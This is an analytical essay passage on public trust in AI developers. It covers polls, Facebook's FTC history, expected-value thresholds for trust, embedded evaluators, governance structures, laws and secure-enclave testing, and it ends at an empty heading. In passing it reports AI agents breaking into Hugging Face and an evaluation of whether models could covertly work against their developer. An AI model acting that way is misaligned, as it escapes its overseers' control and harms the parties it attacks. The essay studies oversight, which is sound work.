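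1. Copy the exact wording on the day the company publishes it, and note the date, the version, who made the promise and who can change it.
2. Decide what would count as keeping the promise, what would count as breaking it, and what would leave the matter unclear. Define any vague terms at this stage, before the company has a reason to prefer one definition.
3. Estimate what the promise will cost when it falls due, and how often careful and careless companies would keep it at that price. Use ranges if a single figure would be a pure guess.
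4. Choose a few indices, such as the share of staff working on safety, and measure them in the same way on fixed dates.
5. When the promise falls due, ask two people to score it separately. Have them record a change made before the deadline as a revision, and a company's silence as silence.
6. Update the estimate, counting promises that depended on a single decision as one. Before applying the result to a new promise, check whether the new one concerns the same issue and costs about the same.

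Older results should also count for less. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo built a score that can be adapted for this. Each outcome starts with a weight of 1 and loses 0.1 for each year of its age. The score is the total weight of kept promises minus the total weight of broken ones, all divided by the total weight of all promises, including unclear ones.

Suppose a company kept two promises five years ago, left one unclear three years ago and broke one last year. Recent promises get more weight, so each kept promise has a weight of 0.5, the unclear one 0.7 and the broken one 0.9. If a kept promise counts as 1, an unclear one as 0 and a broken one as −1, the company's score is 0.1 divided by 2.6, or about 0.04. With equal weights it would be 0.25. The rate at which promises lose weight with age is a convenient assumption, and the score ignores what the promises cost, so it is useful only for promises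 of similar cost.

The table shows how an observer might fill in the record for two promises that are still in effect. The rates in the last row are guesses.

| | OpenAI's pledge of computing power | Anthropic's Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, for research on controlling AI far more intelligent than people | a report every three to six months |
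| Due | July 2027 | within six months of the previous report |
| Kept if | a published breakdown shows at least 20% | the report is on time and covers every model that the policy requires |
| Broken if | the breakdown shows less, or reaches 20% only by counting routine product testing | the report is late or omits a required model |
| Unclear if | OpenAI publishes no breakdown | cuts to the public version hide which models it covers |
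| Cost of keeping it | high at first, lower if OpenAI's supply has grown | low |
| How often careful and careless companies would keep it | 70% and 30% | 98% and 90% |

Anyone who tried to fill in the OpenAI column in July 2023 would have noticed that the pledge had no yearly schedule. They could have asked OpenAI for one then, ten months before the team's leaders resigned and the question became awkward for the company to answer.

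## Is public distrust of technology companies rational?

Most people have a general impression of a company or its industry rather than a dated record of its promises, and pollsters ask about that impression. In the United States it is poor. In February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit, 25% had some, and 59% had not too much or none. The 59% figure was the same as in August 2024.

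Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank or a supermarket, so it shows less about AI developers than Pew's does.

Other surveys are much more favourable. Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026), a 28-country survey by a public relations firm, found that 73% of people trusted technology businesses "to do what is right". That was three points lower than the year before, but technology still tied with education as the most trusted of 17 industries. Edelman counted a score of 6 or more on a nine-point scale as trust. It also asked about technology in general, and included many countries where people trust most institutions.

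Wording can turn a negative result into a positive one, even within one company's polling. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives two results from the pollster Morning Consult as net trust, the share of people who trust minus the share who don't. AI companies as a group scored −14 for using AI responsibly, but ten named AI brands averaged +8.5 for doing the right thing. People may judge a product they know more kindly than the industry that makes it.

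| Survey | What it asked about | Where and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | US, February 2026 | 33% at least some, 59% little or none |
| Gallup | trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | US, 2026 | 27% a lot or some |
| Laughlin | trust in AI companies to use AI responsibly | US, May 2026 | net −14 |
| Laughlin | trust in ten named AI brands to do the right thing | US, April 2026 | net +8.5 on average |
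| Edelman | trust in technology businesses to do what is right | 28 countries, October–November 2025 | 73% |

Morning Consult also showed people a list of statements about AI companies. Only 13% agreed that the companies were sincerely interested in limiting the harms of their products, and 31% agreed that they put profit before the public good. While 12% agreed that the companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy, 28% agreed that untrustworthy people ran the companies, so at least 60% endorsed neither statement about the leaders.

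### Differences between countries

Net trust in ChatGPT ranges from 80 in Nigeria and 73 in India to 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada, according to Laughlin. OpenAI offers much the same product and makes the same promises everywhere, so its conduct can't explain most of these differences. People in some countries trust institutions more in general. Edelman's index of trust in business, government, the media and charities is 74 in India and 72 in Nigeria, but 47 in the United States. Its online samples also lean towards younger, richer and more urban people in countries such as Nigeria, where only 39% of the population uses the internet.

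A company's nationality also affects trust. In Edelman's survey, 75% of Canadians trusted Canadian companies but only 44% trusted foreign ones, which may partly explain Canadians' low opinion of an American chatbot. Jones (2026) reports in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* that trust in technology companies is about 30 points lower in the United States than in China, with a wider gap for AI companies. She connects China's high figure with its tight control of information, which can keep people from reading about failures that would give them reason to distrust a company.

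Americans also have little faith in government regulation, the alternative to trusting companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which the United States had the least trust of any country surveyed in its own government to regulate AI responsibly, at 31% compared with an average of 54%.

### The case for distrust

The argument that this distrust is rational rests on four premises: a company profits from being believed, outsiders can't check what it tells them, past assurances have failed, and trusting a careless company does more harm than distrusting a careful one. The first two mean that a promise should barely change anyone's estimate of how likely a company is to be careful. The failed assurances lower that estimate, and the difference in harm means that even a fairly high estimate may not justify trust.

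AI companies have a clear commercial reason to make safety claims. Business Standard describes safety as part of how developers present their products and distinguish them from competitors'. These claims are hard to check, even for professional buyers. Sachin Panicker, chief AI officer of the software company Fulcrum Digital, told the paper that his firm builds on models it doesn't control, and that the tests and safety documents often come from the same few vendors. A member of the public has far less chance of verifying them.

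Technology companies often keep promises that require little sacrifice, but they have failed to keep some important ones. Facebook is the best-documented example. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. For instance, in December 2009 Facebook changed its site so that friend lists became public even if users had marked them private. The FTC also alleged that Facebook had shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to.

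Facebook settled without admitting the charges. Under an order that became final in August 2012, it had to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices and get users' consent before overriding their settings. It also had to undergo outside assessments every two years for 20 years, and it faced penalties of up to $16,000 per violation. On paper, this was a much stronger commitment than any voluntary promise by an AI developer, because a government agency could punish a breach.

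According to the FTC, Facebook broke the order within months. In December 2012 it removed a notice from its privacy settings warning users that apps their friends installed could collect their information, although the apps could still do so. About 270,000 people installed one such app, a personality quiz. Its developer passed data on as many as 87 million people to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In 2017, assessors Facebook had hired reported that its privacy controls were working effectively. Journalists exposed the Cambridge Analytica affair in March 2018, more than five years after Facebook removed the notice.

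In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order, by far the largest privacy penalty until then and about 9% of its 2018 revenue. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it would do too little to change the company's behaviour. Investors seem to have thought Facebook could afford it, since the share price rose on the day newspapers reported the deal.

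This record is a strong reason to doubt what Facebook, now Meta, says about personal data. It is weaker evidence about other companies, which have different managers and may not depend on advertising. It still gives outsiders a reason to place little trust, at first, in promises that nobody can enforce, because even a promise backed by assessors and fines failed for years before the public found out.

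### How high is the bar?

Let *p* be the probability that a company is trustworthy. People who trust it gain *G* if it deserves their trust and lose *L* if it betrays them, while people who don't trust it gain and lose nothing. Trusting the company is therefore worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). This threshold is 50% if the gain and the loss are equal, and 90% if the loss is nine times the gain.

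Suppose trusting a company brings a gain of 10 if it is trustworthy and a loss of 90 if it is not, and there is an 80% chance that it is trustworthy. The expected gain is 8 and the expected loss is 18, so people do better by not trusting the company, even though it is probably trustworthy.

A 90% threshold is hard to reach. An observer who starts with a 30% estimate would need evidence that is 21 times as likely from a careful company as from a careless one. The fairly good signal in the earlier example, with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise that estimate only to 63%.

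The bar also depends on what people are trusting the company to do. Someone who plans a holiday with a chatbot might save an evening or end up in a bad hotel, so a 50% estimate may be enough. A government that lets a developer inspect itself may save a little money and risk a disaster. If the possible loss is 999 times the gain, the bar is 99.9%. So someone can use ChatGPT every day and reject OpenAI's assurances about catastrophic risks without contradiction. This may help explain why *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, while confidence in the companies didn't improve. The 2024 question about chatbot use was slightly different.

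It also makes the polls harder to interpret. Someone who tells Pew that she has little confidence in AI companies may think they are dishonest, or she may think they are probably honest but be unwilling to risk relying on them.

The formula assumes that people lose nothing by refusing to trust a company. They might lose something if they turned away from a careful developer and ended up with a worse one. If that loss is *C*, the threshold for trust falls to (*L* − *C*)/(*G* + *L*). If *C* is 20 in the example above, the threshold falls from 90% to 70%. People can also try to reduce *L* by demanding protection. Gallup found in separate research that majorities of Americans favour government regulation of AI and independent expert testing.

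### What rational distrust requires

The political theorist Russell Hardin argued in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that to trust someone is to believe that their interests include yours, usually because they want the relationship to continue. In his account, trust concerns a particular matter, so a person can trust Google to deliver her email but distrust it with her location. Distrust is the belief that the other party's interests exclude or conflict with yours on that matter. Someone who says only that she distrusts technology companies hasn't specified what she expects them to do.

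Hardin's definition also means that distrust may be rational for some people and not for others. A business that spends millions of dollars a year on Claude can take its money elsewhere, so Anthropic has a reason to consider that business's interests. The about half of American adults who have never used a chatbot have no spending to withdraw, but they could still suffer from a cyberattack carried out with one.

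He distinguished distrust from a lack of trust, which people have when they know too little to trust or distrust someone. Most Americans lack trust in Anthropic in this sense. In March and April 2026, after weeks of headlines about its dispute with the Pentagon, 73% of Americans polled by Morning Consult said they didn't know or had no opinion about whether to trust the company.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, thinks society should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust. This means trusting those who deserve it and not those who don't. To decide, people need evidence that someone is honest, competent and reliable at a particular task. Overall polling figures can't show whether trust is well placed. The drop from 31% to 27% in Gallup's survey, for example, doesn't show whether the people who changed their minds had stopped trusting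 careless companies or careful ones.

O'Neill also suggests a way of tying hands, in which people show they are trustworthy by making themselves vulnerable, as a shop does when it lets customers return goods without giving a reason.

### The case against blanket distrust

Companies differ, and someone who distrusts them all equally can't reward the better ones. Their scores on the White House commitments, for example, varied widely. Even if the scores partly measure how much each company publishes, a customer who ignores them has no reason to prefer a company that publishes its safety tests to one that doesn't.

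Whether people should judge technology companies individually or distrust them all depends on the stakes. Suppose that three companies out of ten are careful, and that a fairly good judge trusts all three but also two of the seven careless ones. If trusting a careful company gains her 10 and trusting a careless one loses her 10, she gains 30 and loses 20, which is better than trusting nobody. If each loss is 90 instead, she still gains 30 but loses 180, and she would have done better to distrust everyone. Blanket distrust is therefore reasonable for catastrophic risks unless people can judge companies very accurately, but for everyday decisions it ignores useful information.

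Blanket distrust can also discourage the restraint that distrustful people want. In the earlier example, a careful company stops delaying products because outsiders dismiss every delay as publicity. A delay costs that company 60 and gains it 100 if everyone finds it credible. If the gain shrinks in proportion to the share of the audience that dismisses the delay, the company will stop delaying products once that share exceeds 40%.

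Large customers, investors and potential employees may be a more important audience than the general public, though. They can provide most of the reward for restraint, and they have more reason than the public to examine what a company has done. Only 6% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they used Claude, for example, but Anthropic gets much of its revenue from businesses.

Hardin pointed out that distrust also keeps people from discovering that they were wrong about others, because they refuse to deal with them. This is less of a problem with AI developers, because people who avoid them can still learn from what happens to everyone else.

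### Does trust follow conduct?

Republicans' and Democrats' confidence in AI companies has moved in opposite directions, whereas it would be expected to move in roughly the same direction if distrust were a response to what companies do. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly. By 2026, Gottfried and colleagues report, the figure had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. The national figure stayed at 59% only because these changes cancelled out.

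Views of the government changed even more. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The obvious explanation is that a Republican president had replaced a Democratic one. Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* (2024) describes an earlier Edelman survey with the opposite partisan gap, in which 38% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans trusted AI companies.

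Distrust based on party loyalty isn't necessarily irrational. Several technology executives became visibly closer to the Trump administration after the 2024 election. In Hardin's terms, a Democrat could reasonably conclude that her interests had become a smaller part of these companies' own. But this doesn't explain why Democrats' distrust should extend to companies without such ties, or to safety testing.

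Trust does sometimes respond to events. The Ponemon Institute, which studies privacy, found that the share of Facebook users who thought the company was committed to protecting their personal information fell from 79% in 2017 to under 30% after the Cambridge Analytica story broke. But users were reacting to the news rather than to the conduct it reported. The developer of a quiz app had collected the data years earlier, and most users still trusted Facebook in 2017 because they didn't know about it.

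Changes in trust in individual AI brands are harder to explain. Laughlin finds that xAI's net trust fell by 5.5 points over the year to April 2026, the most of any leading brand. The public may have been reacting to the antisemitic messages that its chatbot Grok posted in July 2025. But trust in Perplexity, an AI search company with no scandal on that scale, fell by almost as much. Google's Gemini gained 6 points, probably because Google introduced it to so many people. Anthropic gained only 1.4 points in the year that it refused the Pentagon's terms, a change small enough to be due to chance.

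Among people who had an opinion, the ratio of trust to distrust was higher for Anthropic than for Meta AI. 17% of Americans said they trusted Anthropic and 9% said they distrusted it, compared with 38% and 30% for Meta AI. This difference is consistent with the two companies' records, but it could also reflect who has heard of them. Nearly everyone has an impression of Facebook, while the people who know about Anthropic may be unusually interested in AI.

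The evidence suggests that trust loosely follows conduct that becomes news, and that party affiliation and familiarity also influence it heavily. Much public distrust may therefore be justified by arguments that distrustful people have never considered.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow the development of its most advanced systems. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind agreed. Critics quickly objected, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026). David Sacks, a technology investor and White House adviser on AI, had repeatedly called the push for oversight an attempt at regulatory capture (bending regulation to an industry's advantage). He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley had also argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading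 developers could preserve their lead.

In June, OpenAI and Anthropic were both talking about a coordinated slowdown and had just announced preliminary filings for stock market listings. The academic Gary Marcus told Daily Sabah that the talk "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing" and was meant to answer a public backlash against AI.

These critics had good reasons to be suspicious. By September, Anthropic was preparing to raise about $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion, and outsiders couldn't see what its managers really believed. Rules that slowed everybody down could protect Anthropic's position. The proposed remedy also raised doubts, because AI companies have often paid the organisations that review them, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* points out.

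The reaction also had the faults of blanket distrust. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and let them publish their findings. People who make a general charge of regulatory capture fail to distinguish companies that offer this from companies that only say they favour a slowdown. They also ignore what the proposal might cost the companies. Global markets fell on the next trading day after a pause was suggested, which could hurt a company about to sell shares. A 1% reduction in Anthropic's expected valuation would make its owners $20 billion poorer on paper.

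Gavin Baker, a prominent technology investor, thought that Amodei was surely sincere, but also that the measures Amodei proposed would be good for his business in the long run. Because both can be true, a warning that serves the speaker's interests is weak evidence for or against the speaker's sincerity.

Suppose that 80% of careful companies in Anthropic's position would call for a slowdown, and that 60% of careless ones would do the same for the commercial benefit. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so an observer who thought there was a 30% chance that the company was careful should raise that estimate to 36% after hearing the call. The commercial benefit removes most of the call's value as evidence of good faith, because it gives careless companies a reason to make the same call.

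A profit motive alone doesn't make the warning evidence of bad faith, because careless companies would also have to be more likely than careful ones to issue it. A careful company would get the same commercial benefit from a slowdown and would also fear the danger, so it has at least as much reason to speak. Careful companies could still be less likely to issue a warning if they tended to keep quiet, perhaps to avoid attracting more investors to the race, but a critic would need to show that they do. Someone who gave Anthropic a 10% chance of being careful before the essay should give it about 13% afterwards. She can still distrust the company because of its record or the size of the risk, but not because of the essay.

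The same reasoning applies to the accusers. Sacks belonged to an administration that wanted rapid AI development. Olson notes that the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft have embraced AI models that anyone can download and adapt, which new rules might restrict. People with such interests would make the charge of regulatory capture whether or not it was true, so their accusation is weak evidence for it.

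What the companies do next would be better evidence, because the accusations imply different behaviour. If the developers want to shut out competitors, they will push for rules with high fixed costs and resist exemptions for small companies. If they are trying to impress investors, their interest in slowing down should fade once the shares are on sale. Neither motive would give a company much reason to accept a limit that restricted it more than its competitors and continued after the listing.

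## Which outside checks can make a safety promise believable?

An outsider who distrusts a company can still rely on its promise if somebody else would notice and punish a breach. Outside checks on AI developers now include evaluators who work on their premises, trusts and foundations with power over their boards, and laws. An outsider can judge each check by asking whether anyone outside the company can see a breach, who can punish it, and whether the company can remove the check on its own. A check that does well on all three counts constrains the company, but failure on any of them leaves outsiders partly dependent on the company's goodwill.

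### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model by its own staff. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

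In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic was the first to start, with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

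These terms were soon tested when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that something is missing. But they can't check the reasoning and have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR has less reason to mislead them.

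OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares their terms with those of two of Anthropic's evaluators.

| Company and evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | assess risks, incidents and safety practices | some information off limits; redactions |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | review a Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | needs approval to publish |
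| OpenAI: Apollo Research | find out whether models could covertly work against their developer | four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| OpenAI: METR | look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | first phase covers that run only |
| OpenAI: Transluce | review OpenAI's own alignment tests | six weeks; models, documents and researchers approved in advance |
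| OpenAI: Goodfire | analyse the inner workings of models during training | works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves who is on the assessment teams and which staff they can speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

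In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI with choosing credible evaluators but thinks it has retreated from Altman's pledge. By the end of November, Anthropic had come close to keeping its promise with one evaluator. OpenAI had not yet kept its own, though it calls its agreements with the evaluators a first phase. It is too early to judge the results, because a six-week pilot announced in mid-November could not finish before late December.

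Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. But it obtained the right to report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and to explain how the refusal limits the conclusions, so OpenAI can't rely on a refusal staying hidden from readers.

Evaluators also need employees who will tell them where to look. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, employees who fear dismissal will probably say less to evaluators.

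No evaluator at either company can stop a release. Evaluators can embarrass the company by publishing their findings, but only if someone with influence over it cares. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who said outside testing may become a "checkbox exercise" without a duty to fix what testers find. The companies can also end these voluntary arrangements, though doing so would embarrass them.

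### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a two-year experiment on environmental audits of factories in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to payment alone.

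Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. But it will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluations, and it has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it could lose that partnership. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter before OpenAI announced its programme that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

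Olson reports a different objection to METR, which is that sceptics in the industry think its many financial and personal ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 for the research centre where METR began. Holden Karnofsky, who was helping to lead Open Philanthropy at the time, later led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

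METR says it runs on donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts significant free use of the companies' models, which it needs for both its research and its evaluations.

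Anthropic doesn't pay METR for its verdicts, but METR still depends on developers for access, which they can withdraw. Its staff may also have friends at these companies or hope to work there. METR's conduct is therefore better evidence of its independence than its list of donors. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). It found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. An evaluator that wanted to protect Anthropic would probably not have published this criticism.

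Anthropic then gave METR more access, which is also modest evidence in Anthropic's favour, because a company looking for an easy verdict would have preferred an evaluator that had never criticised it. Competitors could still worry that METR would be stricter with them than with Anthropic. Applying the same tests to several developers would help to address that concern. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that AI companies should finance evaluators through an independent grant-making body. This would be closer to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, especially if the body also assigned the evaluators.

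### A trust and a foundation

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Outsiders cannot easily enforce this purpose, so each company has added a body meant to protect it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the company's directors, and its share of the board was designed to grow in stages to a majority. The trustees choose their own successors and own no Anthropic shares, so they can replace directors who ignore safety and lose no money by it. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the Trust's powers grow. Management can't abolish the Trust alone, but it might persuade shareholders to, and a stock market listing would change who those shareholders are.

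The Trust is not publicly known to have overruled Anthropic's management. It didn't stop the company from withdrawing its pledge to pause, although the trustees may have agreed with that decision. The lack of open conflict is weak evidence, since it could mean that managers anticipate the trustees' wishes or that the trustees rarely object.

At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this structure in October 2025 after obtaining 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, thinks the most important concession is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model.

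The committee has used its authority. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, committee chair Zico Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had delayed other releases. No one has publicly shown that Anthropic's Trust has done as much. Kolter also said that nobody had resisted, so the delays don't show what would happen if management strongly disagreed.

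As of September 2026, the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, except for Kolter, who sat only on the foundation's. The agreements gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring to appoint a second director who sat only on the foundation's board. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had dedicated staff to oversee the company, and the committee's members work part-time. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the agents' behaviour in the weeks before they broke into Hugging Face.

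OpenAI made these concessions to two state governments, so it can't drop them as easily as it could rewrite its own policy. But formal control has failed at OpenAI before. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days he had a deal to return. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't run the company without its staff and investors.

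### When a framework becomes law

California's SB 53, the law at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, makes published safety frameworks enforceable. It forbids developers with annual revenue above $500 million from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic reportedly reached $30 billion in annual revenue in 2026, or $1 million in less than 20 minutes, so bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit are probably stronger deterrents than the fine.

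New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. When a law relies on disclosure, a prosecutor may not know that a company has skipped a promised test. Illinois will address this weakness by requiring audits from 2028.

The European Union's AI Act allows larger penalties. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $30 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $900 million. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a developer can't escape that duty by promising very little.

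California's SB 53 still lets a company choose how much to promise. In May 2026, OpenAI adopted a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The older framework provides for work with third parties on evaluations, while under the new one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The older one also applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally, while the new one mostly covers models it releases. This is weak evidence that OpenAI is careless, because even a careful company's lawyers would advise it to promise less once breaking a promise was illegal. But it shows that a law can make promises more reliable while also making them less demanding.

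Law can also help a careful company by binding its competitors. In the earlier example, a pause cost 100, and 70 of that came from competitors carrying on. A law that made them all pause would remove the 70. None of these laws requires a general pause, so their actual benefit is smaller. But a careful company that spends months on tests can at least expect its competitors to face penalties if they skip tests they have promised. The laws give it less protection from developers that don't do business where they apply.

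Once a law requires every developer to admit auditors, doing so no longer signals a company's good faith, although outsiders also have less need for such a signal. A company can still send a signal by supporting the law before it passes. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives that would require leading developers to host outside evaluators. The law would be more expensive for a company with something to hide, so OpenAI's support is some evidence of good faith. But supporting a bill costs little if it is unlikely to pass. If a law would cost a company 50 and has a 10% chance of passing, the expected cost of backing it is at most 5, even if the bill could not pass without the company's support.

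A company may also support a law to gain an advantage over competitors. If it already hosts evaluators, it would have little to change, while its competitors would have to catch up. It might also support a weak federal law, hoping to replace stricter state laws. Anthropic already had a published framework when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, so it could have been motivated by concern for safety, a wish to burden competitors, or both. However, the law's revenue threshold makes it a poor way to keep out start-ups. Support would be more convincing if a company asked for stricter duties than it already met, and kept asking when the bill was close to passing.

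### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord with four commitments, which Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes. Each company promised to:

- set up internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, misalignment and unintended hacking
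- give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- make an independent committee of the board responsible for overseeing this work

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Like the 2023 White House commitments, it depends on companies' willingness to follow it. A company could hire a friendly auditor, receive a confidential report and claim to have kept the third promise.

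The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when it announced its four assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It may also have made a weaker programme easier to defend. Altman had promised employee-level access 17 days before the signing, while the accord asks only for an independent assessment. OpenAI's November programme falls short of Altman's promise but plausibly satisfies the accord.

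The table applies the three questions to each check.

| Check | Can outsiders see a breach? | Who can punish it? | Can the company undo it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR can see much of it, the public less | nobody directly; METR can publish | yes, at a cost to its reputation |
| OpenAI's assessors | only within the agreed scope | nobody directly; assessors can publish | yes, at a cost to its reputation |
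| Anthropic's Trust | trustees may; the public rarely | trustees, by replacing directors | no, but shareholders can |
| OpenAI's foundation | its committee may; the public rarely | the committee and two attorneys general | not the concessions it made to the states |
| California's SB 53 | partly, through required disclosures | the attorney general | no, but it can weaken its framework |
| EU AI Act | regulators can demand information | the European Commission | no |
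| White House accord | rarely | nobody | yes |

### Claims that outsiders can verify

Technical tools could let outsiders check a claim without seeing all the information behind it. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and colleagues (2020) argued that developers should make claims specific enough to verify. They proposed supporting those claims with measures including audits, rewards for people who find flaws, records of how developers built a system, and secure hardware.

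In his later essay, Brundage points to precedents from arms control. Inspectors routinely visit chemical factories to confirm that they aren't making weapons, under rules that protect trade secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union also jointly tested whether they could detect each other's underground nuclear explosions. Brundage also proposes paying whistleblowers who expose false safety claims, for instance by reporting that a company had shown its auditors the wrong model. Inspectors could easily miss this deception, but some employees would know about it. The rewards would need careful design, because they could also encourage people to invent accusations or leak dangerous technology.

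A recent trial addressed another problem, that developers don't want to hand over their models and testers don't want to reveal their questions. In August 2026 AVERI, a research institute that Brundage founded, reported on a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even its operator can't read. Both sides approved the code first. The encrypted questions and model weights entered the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt the results, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This kept AVERI from copying the model and Google from training it to pass the questions, which Google never saw.

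This method can verify how a particular model answers particular questions. It can't show whether a company ignores warnings from its staff or lets its agents run without supervision, the kinds of failure that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. Evaluators still have to examine records and speak to people to find such failures.

### Security and false reassurance

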